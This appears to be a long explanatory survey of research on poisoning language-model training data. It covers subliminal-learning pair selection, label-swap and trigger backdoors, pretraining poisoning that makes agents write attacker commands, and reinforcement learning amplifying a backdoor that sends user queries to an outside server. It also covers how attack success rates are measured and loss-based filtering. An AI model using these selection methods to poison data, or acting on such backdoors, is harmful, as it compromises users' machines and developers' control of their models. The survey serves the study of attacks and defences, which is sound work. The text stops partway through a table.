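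$$\Delta(s)=\big(\log\Pr_M[r^+\mid p,s]-\log\Pr_M[r^-\mid p,s]\big)-\big(\log\Pr_M[r^+\mid p]-\log\Pr_M[r^-\mid p]\big)$$

The first bracket is the scoring model's preference for the chosen response with the instruction $s$, and the second is its preference without the instruction. A pair gets a high score if the instruction strengthens that preference.

An invented example is a pair of answers to a question about household budgets. Without an instruction, the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, a preference of 2. With an instruction to love owls, it gives them −41 and −44, a preference of 3. The pair's score is the increase in preference, which is 1, although the instruction made both answers less likely and neither mentions an owl.

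Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, summarises the remaining steps. The attacker divides each score by the length of the responses, discards the pairs with negative scores and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. The victim model then trains on those pairs and never sees the instruction. LLS is black-box because the attacker needs only a proxy's output probabilities. It is also pointwise, and the theory behind it suggests why this can work on sets of thousands of examples, even though pointwise scoring gave poor results on sets of two to five.

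### How weak correlations add up

The theory is meant to explain subliminal learning, an effect that other researchers reported in 2025. The standard example in Shetty, Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, is a teacher model instructed to love owls. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them then names the owl as its favourite animal much more often, even though none of the training data mentions an owl. The original effect transferred poorly between different models. According to the Stanford slides, numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5.

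Imagine a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each cell holds the log-probability that a model gives to that response. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built samples of such tables from a wide range of models and found that they have low approximate rank, which means that far fewer numbers than there are cells can reproduce them well. Aden-Ali and colleagues turn this finding into a hypothesis about all texts:

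$$\log\Pr_M[r\mid p,s]\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ describes the instruction, and $\psi(p,r)$ describes the prompt and response. The angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The vectors have roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

Giving the model an instruction moves it from $\phi(\varnothing)$, its position with no instruction, to $\phi(s)$. If $v$ stands for that movement, the score of a pair becomes

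$$\Delta(s)\approx\langle v,\ \psi(p,r^+)-\psi(p,r^-)\rangle$$

A high score therefore means that the difference between the two responses points in the same direction as the instruction. Shetty and colleagues assume that fine-tuning barely changes $\psi$ and mostly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the direction of the sum of the training examples. If that sum points along $v$, the trained model behaves as though it had received the instruction. Subliminal learning fits this account because the numbers a teacher writes under an instruction are, on average, more likely with the instruction than without it.

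An idealised calculation shows how much the number of pairs matters. Suppose each pair's difference is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along $v$ is typically about 0.01, and negative as often as positive. In 25,000 random pairs, these components mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1.6. If the attacker keeps only pairs with a positive component, 25,000 of them add up to about 200 along $v$, compared with about 158 in all other directions combined. With only 100 selected pairs, the totals are about 0.8 along $v$ and 10 in all other directions, so the owl signal would be lost among the pairs' other effects.

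Real examples don't point in random directions. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-tuning examples are often less diverse and all lean towards some other behaviour, which may make selection less effective. They expect preference pairs to cover more directions, probably because subtracting one response from the other removes much of what the two share.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) gives an informal theorem. If the linear approximation holds and the scoring model is close to the victim's starting point, then for any model that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs, the shift in its preferences on those pairs correlates with the shift the instruction would have caused. This guarantee concerns the direction of the shift and doesn't predict how often the model will mention an owl. It also doesn't cover a victim that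 differs greatly from the scoring model, a case that requires the further assumption that different models represent prompts and responses similarly. The Stanford slides list as an open question whether low rank explains these effects.

### Owls, elephants and Spanish

Aden-Ali and colleagues used Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They scored the pairs with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and kept the top tenth.

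In the animal test, the researchers removed every example that mentioned the target animal. After training, they asked the model ten general-knowledge questions 100 times each, with no system prompt, and counted the answers that mentioned the animal. One answer on personal budgeting used the phrase "the elephant in the bushes" to refer to large unexpected bills. In the language test, they kept only English examples, but the trained model answered in Spanish. They also induced a hostile persona, so the method isn't limited to harmless quirks.

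Removing explicit mentions of a preference doesn't remove every clue to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) examined phantom transfer, a related effect in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary requests and a filter removes the answers that refer to the preference. About one in 200 of the filtered answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often in one test. Some owl-related associations could have survived in the LLS data too. The Spanish result is harder to explain this way, although English answers can still be about Spain.

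The selected pairs also changed models with other architectures, as the theory predicts. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, which is mainly about SALVE, a method for recovering the hidden instruction. They used a one-billion-parameter model to score 740,000 preference pairs from Tulu 2.5 and kept 25,000 for each of two traits, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They then trained the scoring model and four unrelated models of seven or eight billion parameters on the selected pairs. They also trained on a random subset, because any 25,000 pairs might change a model's manner. The selected pairs increased the target trait relative to both training on the random subset and no training. A proxy can thus be much smaller than the victim and come from a different developer.

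### When the effect appears

Feng and colleagues repeated LLS with an instruction to love owls on four public datasets, using a one-billion-parameter model as both scorer and victim:

| Dataset | Pairs scored | Share with a positive score | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,550,000 | 48% | 37,209 |
| SHP | 327,976 | 47% | 15,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,878 | 47% | 14,995 |
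| OpenAssistant | 32,939 | 42% | 13,978 |

Slightly under half of the pairs in each dataset had positive scores. This fits the idea that ordinary data contains many small correlations, both positive and negative, with an unrelated behaviour.

The result depended on how the victim model was trained. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Wherever the preference for owls transferred, models trained with low-rank adapters acquired it more strongly than models trained by updating all their weights. Increasing the adapter's rank weakened the effect on some datasets and made little difference on others.

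The gap was much larger in the number-sequence version of subliminal learning. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences.

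Feng and colleagues varied the regularisation strength $\beta$ on two datasets. Quadrupling it strengthened the hidden preference, but quadrupling it again undid some or all of the gain. At the lowest values, the model barely acquired the preference or stopped writing coherently. The researchers suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions. A strongly regularised model can't easily memorise thousands of separate pairs, so the easiest way to fit them may be the one small shift they all share.

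These experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually would. For each set-up, the researchers reported the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that produced the most transfer while the model still wrote coherently, but a developer would choose a learning rate for other reasons. Two of the four datasets also had only one training run per set-up.

The candidate pool also matters. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried to select for sycophancy, measured as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. LLS worked on Tulu 2.5, but it did not do meaningfully better than random selection on a dataset in which one large model wrote every chosen response and one small model wrote every rejected response.

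That dataset caused harm without any selection. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and training on pairs of their responses produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, up from about 12%. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. Yet they found no examples of the behaviour in the full preference dataset, of which these pairs made up about half. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. Selection then adds little, because nearly every pair leans the same way and so does a random subset.

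Selection can still help when all the pairs carry some signal. Feng and colleagues had a model answer each question with and without the owl instruction, and treated the answer given with the instruction as the chosen one. A random set of 4,000 such pairs barely transferred the preference, while the 4,000 with the highest LLS scores clearly transferred it at all but the highest adapter rank.

### Poisoning without a poisoned text

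LLS as published has no trigger, so it does not create a backdoor. A model trained on the owl pairs may mention owls in answer to any question, which a developer could notice in ordinary use. A modest increase in sycophancy would be harder to notice.

Feng and colleagues transferred a trigger using a related method. They repeated an experiment in which the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on number sequences learned to do the same when trained with adapters, but not with full fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that LLS could transfer a trigger, because those probabilities gave the students much more information than preference pairs provide.

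LLS comes closer to the definition of data poisoning, because an attacker using it works through the data alone and intends the model to behave in a way its developer doesn't want. LLS leaves the pairs unchanged, whereas *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, assumes an attacker who modifies a small portion of them so that the chosen response has some unintended feature. But a poisoned example can also be one that an attacker adds, so LLS counts as poisoning if the attacker supplies the selected subset, for instance by publishing it as a ready-made dataset. Every pair in the subset is then a poisoned example, even though it was harmless in the original collection. A defence that inspects pairs one at a time would find nothing false in them.

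Blank and colleagues traced sycophancy to ordinary training data. Its cause was much the same, but there was no attacker, so it was an accident rather than poisoning.

The attacker needs unusual control over the dataset, because the attack as tested depends on leaving most of the pairs out. Someone who can only relabel a few comparisons or contribute a few hundred can't carry it out. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the victim's preference data consisted entirely of selected pairs, a poison rate of 100% at that stage. Mixing in clean data would probably weaken the effect. In phantom transfer, Feng and colleagues found that diluting the poisoned answers with clean ones weakened the attack for every type of adapter and for full fine-tuning, and that small poisoned shares had no effect.

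### Swapped labels and triggers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack by annotators who can change only a small share of the preference pairs and want the model to write longer answers, which raises costs on services that charge by length. The method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one. It uses a reward model to exclude the pairs whose reversal would most damage safety training, then swaps the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

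With a poison rate of 5%, the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model for 73.1% of test prompts. Swapping the labels of random pairs in which the shorter answer had won gave 57.1%. Selection also limited the side effects, since 9.9% of the poisoned model's answers were harmful, compared with 13.7% with random swaps and 7.4% for the clean model. In a version with a trigger, the researchers swapped labels only for questions containing "How". The model then wrote longer answers for 70.2% of prompts that began with the word and 54.4% of those without it. Two equally wordy models would each write the longer answer about half the time, so the backdoor worked, but not very reliably.

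*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) examines whether selection can reduce the number of poisoned pairs. The researchers added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the model would learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger appeared. To choose the pairs, they trained a model on clean data and ranked the pairs by how strongly it had learned to favour the chosen response. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs produces the largest errors. Attacks on classifiers favour difficult examples for the same reason.

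With 0.5% of the data poisoned, about 212 pairs, GPT-4 gave Llama 2 7B an average harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5 when the pairs were selected and 2.26 when they were chosen at random. Random choice needed a poison rate of 4% to reach 3.43. GPT-4's ratings therefore support the paper's claim that selection has the same effect as using several times as much poison, but a reward model's ratings were less favourable. The selected 0.5% scored 2.46 on that measure, compared with 3.02 for random poison at 4% and 4.26 at 5%. At 0.1%, selection gave no clear advantage on either measure.

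The paper describes the attack as white-box, because the ranking comes from the victim's own base model after clean training. It is uncertain whether a proxy model could replace the victim's. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top-ranked pairs, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that influential examples are specific to a model. Low overlap doesn't rule out a proxy, though, because image classifiers that ranked examples quite differently have still selected equally strong poison.

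Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower $\beta$ made the model easier to poison, whereas in the LLS experiments a moderately higher $\beta$ strengthened the effect. Both results may be right, because the attacks require different amounts of change. A high $\beta$ discourages the large change needed to make a model answer harmfully after a trigger, but a mild preference for owls requires only a small one. If so, a developer can't protect a model from both attacks just by increasing or decreasing regularisation.

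Even when a model learns a poisoned preference, it may not act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a preference dataset so that a model would speak negatively of AI whenever the topic came up. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity. They measured both the preference and the behaviour:

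| Victim model | Poisoned pairs where the model favours the chosen response, before and after training | ASR, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

By comparison, the same researchers' attacks through ordinary fine-tuning reached an ASR of 82% to 100%. They suggest that the DPO loss explains the difference, because it depends only on the gap in likelihood between two responses. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected response much less likely, so the chosen response may remain very unlikely too.

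Another possible explanation is that the models memorised the poisoned pairs without learning a general preference. The researchers measured the preference on the pairs the model had trained on, but measured the ASR on new prompts. A preference test on new pairs would help distinguish the two explanations. Each figure also comes from a single run. The result is still a good reason to measure what a poisoned model writes, since a near-perfect score on its training preferences coincided with an ASR of only 7%.

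## What attack success rates show and what changes them

Wan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 92.8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for one with 4 billion, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of negative texts that a model labelled positive after fine-tuning on data with 100 poisoned examples. The second is the share of requests for which an agent wrote, in at least one of 32 attempts, a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The agent's model had roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in its pretraining data.

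Wan and colleagues used a score to select their poison examples, while Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs and did not select the strongest. Most research on what else affects ASR also skips this selection, so its results apply to unselected poison.

### One attempt or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands, using only clean data. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters. For each of about 1,000 requests with the trigger, they sampled 32 answers and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. The abstract gives the result as "roughly 92% ASR" and doesn't mention the 32 attempts. An appendix gives the rate for single answers (with the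 range over three training runs in brackets):

| Model and trigger | Success in at least one of 32 answers | Success per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

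The largest model therefore wrote the command about half the time. The researchers defend the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair measure for an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim. For a user who makes one request, the relevant figure is 51%, which is also the one to compare with other papers' single-answer rates.

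No simple formula converts the success rate for single answers into the share of requests that succeed at least once in 32 attempts. In one run with the rare string, 4% of single answers contained the command. If every request had the same 4% chance on each attempt, about 73% would have succeeded at least once, since $1-0.96^{32}\approx 0.73$. The measured figure was 20%, so a minority of requests must have set off the backdoor repeatedly, while most never did.

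Other papers report other kinds of maximum. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat their confidential instructions after a trigger, and one of their measures is the most that leaked in any of ten answers. Some researchers report the highest rate at any point in training. Others report the result for the best poison set, which in the shopping-agent experiment had an ASR of 84%, compared with an average of 8.5%. In all these cases, an accurate headline figure can be far above what an attacker would typically get.

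### What counts as success, and false alarms

An ASR of 10% can be negligible or alarming, depending on the target behaviour. A sentiment classifier chooses among only a few labels, and even a clean one picks the wrong label fairly often. But the clean models that Hu and colleagues trained never wrote the attacker's command in testing, so even a 1% rate is strong evidence of a backdoor. A mislabelled film review also does little harm, whereas an agent that runs an attacker's program on 2% of triggered requests would compromise about 20 machines per thousand such requests.

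Hu and colleagues searched each answer for the command but did not run any commands. A second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the file-path commands would have worked if pasted into a shell, though a sandbox or a request for the user's confirmation could still have stopped them.

The false-alarm rate, or how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, also matters. Hu and colleagues found the command in none of the answers to ordinary shell tasks. When they removed the rare string from the test requests, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command.

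The controls for the file-path trigger are weaker. Its test requests ask the agent to set up software, and at least one mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers excluded download and installation requests because these might set off the behaviour by themselves. They report no test in which a model poisoned with the file-path trigger received setup requests containing another company's path. The kind of request may therefore explain some of the 92.7% and some of the large gap between the two triggers.

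A backdoor can also change a model's ordinary behaviour in ways that a false-alarm rate doesn't measure. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares poisoned models with a model fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy hardly differed on three common benchmarks, but it shifted by −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

### Poison count and poison rate

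Earlier work on pretraining reported the poison as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters with poison rates from 0.1% down to 0.0001%, using poisoned conversations not selected for strength. A backdoor that makes the model write gibberish clearly worked at 0.001% and above. They argue that even 0.1% is practical, because an attacker could tamper with enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of one public training corpus. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so each rate always meant the same amount of poison, and the experiment could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered.

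Souly and colleagues separated them by pretraining models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and by also training the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They gave each combination 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, again unselected, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. As described earlier, 250 documents were enough at every size and 100 were not.

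The two studies agree more closely when the poison is counted in tokens than when it is given as a percentage of the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor began to work clearly somewhere between rates of 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) and 0.001% (a million tokens). In Souly and colleagues' study, 100 documents held about 168,000 tokens and 250 held about 420,000. The threshold may well be similar, although Zhang and colleagues measured it after further training and Souly and colleagues measured it before.

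Souly and colleagues report their main result as an increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rather than as an ASR. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. This shows that the trigger badly disrupts the model's writing on average, but it doesn't show the share of prompts on which this happens.

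They did measure ASR in their fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. A formula they fitted to the results is

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the poison count. According to the formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the data about as well, but the weak dependence on $n$ is clear from the measurements too. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service to switch languages after a trigger, all three datasets, of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%. The learning rate made a much larger difference. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the required number from 20 to 90.

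For every poisoned example in the Llama experiments, the researchers added a clean one in which the model refuses a harmful request that lacks the trigger. They varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated data independently of the poison, so the experiments don't show what effect the poison would have had without those refusals.

A near-constant count is also not a universal one. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" in its own summary. *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 paper on agents, reports extending the small-count result to them, but Hu and colleagues found that 250 documents had no effect on their agents at any size. Even 50,000 documents gave inconsistent results with the rare string:

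| Model | Pretraining tokens | Poison rate | Success in at least one of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Every row has the same number of poisoned examples, and the attack success rate follows neither the poison rate nor model size. Each row is a single training run, and runs in this study varied enormously, so the results probably reflect chance more than poison count, poison rate or model size.

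Attack success also depends on which stage of training is poisoned. Zhang and colleagues could not make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, or 100 million tokens. They found that the models had never learned to answer such requests coherently, with or without safety training. Souly and colleagues did this with a few dozen examples because they started from a model that could already hold a conversation.

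### Larger models

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to one attack but less vulnerable to another. When the attack aimed to produce a positive label, the 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. In the clean-label version, the smaller model's rate was 24.8%, compared with 55.6% in the main experiment. When the attack aimed to make the model fail at any task, the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's performance by 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0.

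Later studies add to the disagreement:

| Study | Target behaviour | Poison selected? | Clean data | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Positive label for negative text | Yes | Same for all sizes | More vulnerable, up to a ceiling |
| Wan and colleagues | Failure at any task | Yes | Same for all sizes | Largest model less vulnerable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | No | Same for all sizes | No clear trend |
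| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt | No | Same for all sizes | More vulnerable |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | No | More for larger models | About equally vulnerable |
| Hu and colleagues | Writing the attacker's command | No | Same for all sizes | More vulnerable |

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. The 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was already close to 100%, so that experiment could not have shown an 11-billion-parameter model to be more vulnerable. In the other experiment, Wan and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy across many kinds of task. That loss depends on how well the model did before and includes errors that the inserted name causes even in a clean model.

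The target behaviour probably matters more. Copying a prompt exactly, writing a working command and applying a learned bias to an unfamiliar task all take some skill, and larger models have more of it. Producing gibberish or failing at a task takes none, and a larger model may be better at carrying on despite a confusing trigger. This would explain every row of the table, but none of the studies tested it. If it is right, small models sometimes look safe only because they can't perform the target behaviour.

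Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of clean text together. They suggest that larger models learn more from each poisoned example and that the extra clean text slightly weakens the poison, so the two effects roughly cancel. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text constant, which isolates the effect of size. But their models span only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the ranges for the two smaller ones overlap. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. That is plausible for this kind of target, but results from three small models are weak evidence about models that much larger.

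### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until the researchers added clean ones, even though clean data is usually thought to dilute poison or, at worst, leave it unaffected. The researchers named the effect after homeopathy's false claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

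In the clearest experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The sequences contained no German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Longer training on the poisoned sequences alone did not produce the effect, and removing the names from all the prompts eliminated it.

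A second experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the criterion for success instead of doing the task. Each poisoned example included an instruction asking for this behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had proposed such instructions, called inoculation prompts, as a safety measure. A model that misbehaves on request during training is less likely to learn to misbehave in general. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 of these examples and asked it unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt present. A second language model judged 6.7% of its answers to be misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training.

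The researchers then replaced four fifths of the examples with the model's own answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction. With the inoculation prompt, the rate rose from about 7% to 16%, although the model now saw only 194 poisoned examples. With the ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, so the inoculation prompt had become a trigger. The effect is modest, and each figure is an average of the highest rates reached in three training runs. But the researchers measured both datasets this way and trained on each for the same number of steps, so neither the use of peak rates nor the length of training explains the increase.

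Their explanation is a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (such as continuing a number sequence) and the trigger. Let $w_{\text{task}}$ and $w_{\text{trig}}$ be the weights that the model gives them. Training then amounts to minimising

$$n_p\,(1-w_{\text{task}}-w_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,w_{\text{task}}^2+c\,w_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term pushes the two weights to add up to 1, so that the model shows the unwanted trait on all $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second term pushes the task's weight towards zero, because the $n_c$ clean examples contain the task without the trait. $q$ is 1 if the clean task is identical to the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent regularisation, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is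 a far more prominent feature than a name, so a model can produce the trait with a smaller change by relying on the task.

An ordinary chat contains the trigger but not the task, so the strength of the backdoor is simply the trigger's weight. Solving for it gives

$$w_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

The paper illustrates this with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. Without clean data, the task gets 30 times as much weight as the trigger, and 5,000 poisoned examples give the trigger a weight of only 0.03. The model has learned the trait but associates it with number sequences, a task that doesn't involve conversation. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the task no longer predicts the trait, and the trigger's weight rises to 0.76. Clean reviews had a similar effect in the James Bond example.

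The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help, and the experiments mostly confirm this. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 15.7% with the closely matching data. In the German experiment, general instructions had no effect. The pattern was the same in an image classifier, where clean pictures of the digits that the researchers had poisoned raised the ASR on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%, while the same number of clean pictures of those other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

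Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and some results don't fit it. One model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned sequences alone, although under the formula no amount of poison can work well without clean data. Muhamed and colleagues found that doubling the clean data could reduce the ASR to zero, but under the formula clean data can't weaken a backdoor. Their training sets already contained plenty of clean examples, so the extra ones probably added little contrast and mostly reduced the poison's share of each training step. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar decline once a typical batch contained no poisoned example.

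A comment on the forum post *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that clean examples "push back" against a behaviour meant to appear everywhere, but not against a backdoor, because they never show the model what to do when the trigger is present.

All the language-model experiments on homeopathic learning fine-tuned small models on poison that the researchers constructed rather than selected. Even so, they show that a developer can't rule out harm by training a model on a suspicious dataset alone, because the dataset may still be harmful when mixed with others.

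### What later training removes and what it amplifies

Developers often train a model further on clean data after the stage that an attacker might have poisoned. Whether this removes a backdoor seems to depend on whether the new data contradicts the bad behaviour.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, later training did not remove the backdoor. The ASR of the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger (again over 32 answers) was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before these stages it averaged 30.2%, with runs between 1.3% and 85.0%, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean instruction tuning therefore made the backdoor usable. With the rare string as the trigger, reinforcement learning reduced the ASR slightly, from 13.8% to 10.5%. The gibberish backdoor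 that Zhang and colleagues planted also survived both instruction tuning and preference training.

Souly and colleagues had more success in removing backdoors. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples were enough to bring the ASR below 30%. The same treatment reduced the ASR almost to zero in Pythia, an open model they had poisoned during pretraining. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they trained the model against the behaviour the attacker wanted, which was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target the training this precisely.

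Less targeted training can also weaken a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama model on clean data, the attack success rate fell close to zero after about 100,000 examples. Further clean pretraining also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been spread across the training batches.

Reinforcement learning can instead raise the attack success rate. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the instruction-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with unselected examples in which the model forwards the user's question to an outside server. After instruction tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, with rewards for correct answers, then raised the rate to 40–98% on the training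 questions and 13–30% on questions from other datasets.

The server caused the increase by returning correct answers. This form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. An answer that used the server usually scored above average, so each rare call made the next one more likely. For Qwen3-8B, the measured rate stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from about 10% to 30% in the same run, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have thought the training was going well.

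Lai and colleagues also tested a version with a trigger. Qwen3-8B called the server in about 30% of held-out tests with the trigger and in none without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 called it in 73% of tests with the trigger and in 7% of those without it, and a developer could well notice that 7%.

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and Lai and colleagues expect it to suppress behaviour that lowers reward, so the result doesn't mean that it strengthens backdoors in general. Hu and colleagues' agents fit this account, because their reinforcement-learning tasks came from a clean dataset in which the attacker's command would have earned no reward. The attack also requires the training environment to let the model contact outside servers, which a developer can prevent.

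Amplification also needs the backdoor to be strong enough at the start. The same training failed to amplify it in a second version of Qwen3-8B, which was trained on less poisoned data. How much less is unclear, because the paper gives that version's poison rate as 2% but elsewhere reports that less than 1% of the instruction-tuning data was poisoned in all its experiments.

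## Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data

A developer can also try to remove poisoned examples from the data. This may work against many of the selection rules described earlier, because they pick examples that a proxy model gets wrong. If the victim model gets the same examples wrong early in its training, its errors can help the developer find the poisoned examples.

For the word-counting classifier, the link is exact. If a text labelled positive has a loss of $L$ and mentions the trigger $x_T$ times, the gradient on the trigger's weight has the size

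$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}\right|=x_T\,(1-e^{-L})$$

Among texts that mention the trigger equally often, those with the highest loss raise its weight most. The scathing review labelled positive ($z=-2$) has a loss of 2.13, while the warm one ($z=2$) has a loss of 0.13, so a developer who sorts the data by loss will find the scathing review near the top.

### Removing the examples with the highest loss

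Wan and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs (passes through the training data) on the ten datasets with 100 dirty-label examples. They then computed its loss on every training example and removed those with the highest losses. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half the poison. A model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond, down from 92.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by 3.0%.

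The filter discarded roughly 320 of the about 5,000 training examples, of which 50 were poisoned and 270 were harmless. Deleting 6.3% of the data at random would have removed only about six poisoned examples, so sorting by loss did eight times better than chance. But the 50 poisoned examples that remained were enough for a fairly strong attack. Removing a fixed share of the poison is a weak defence if attacks need only a near-constant number of examples. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, an attacker who planted 500 poisoned documents and lost half of them would still have had 250, which was enough at every model size.

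The filter also depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss:

| Training before measuring the loss | Share of the data to discard to remove half of the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
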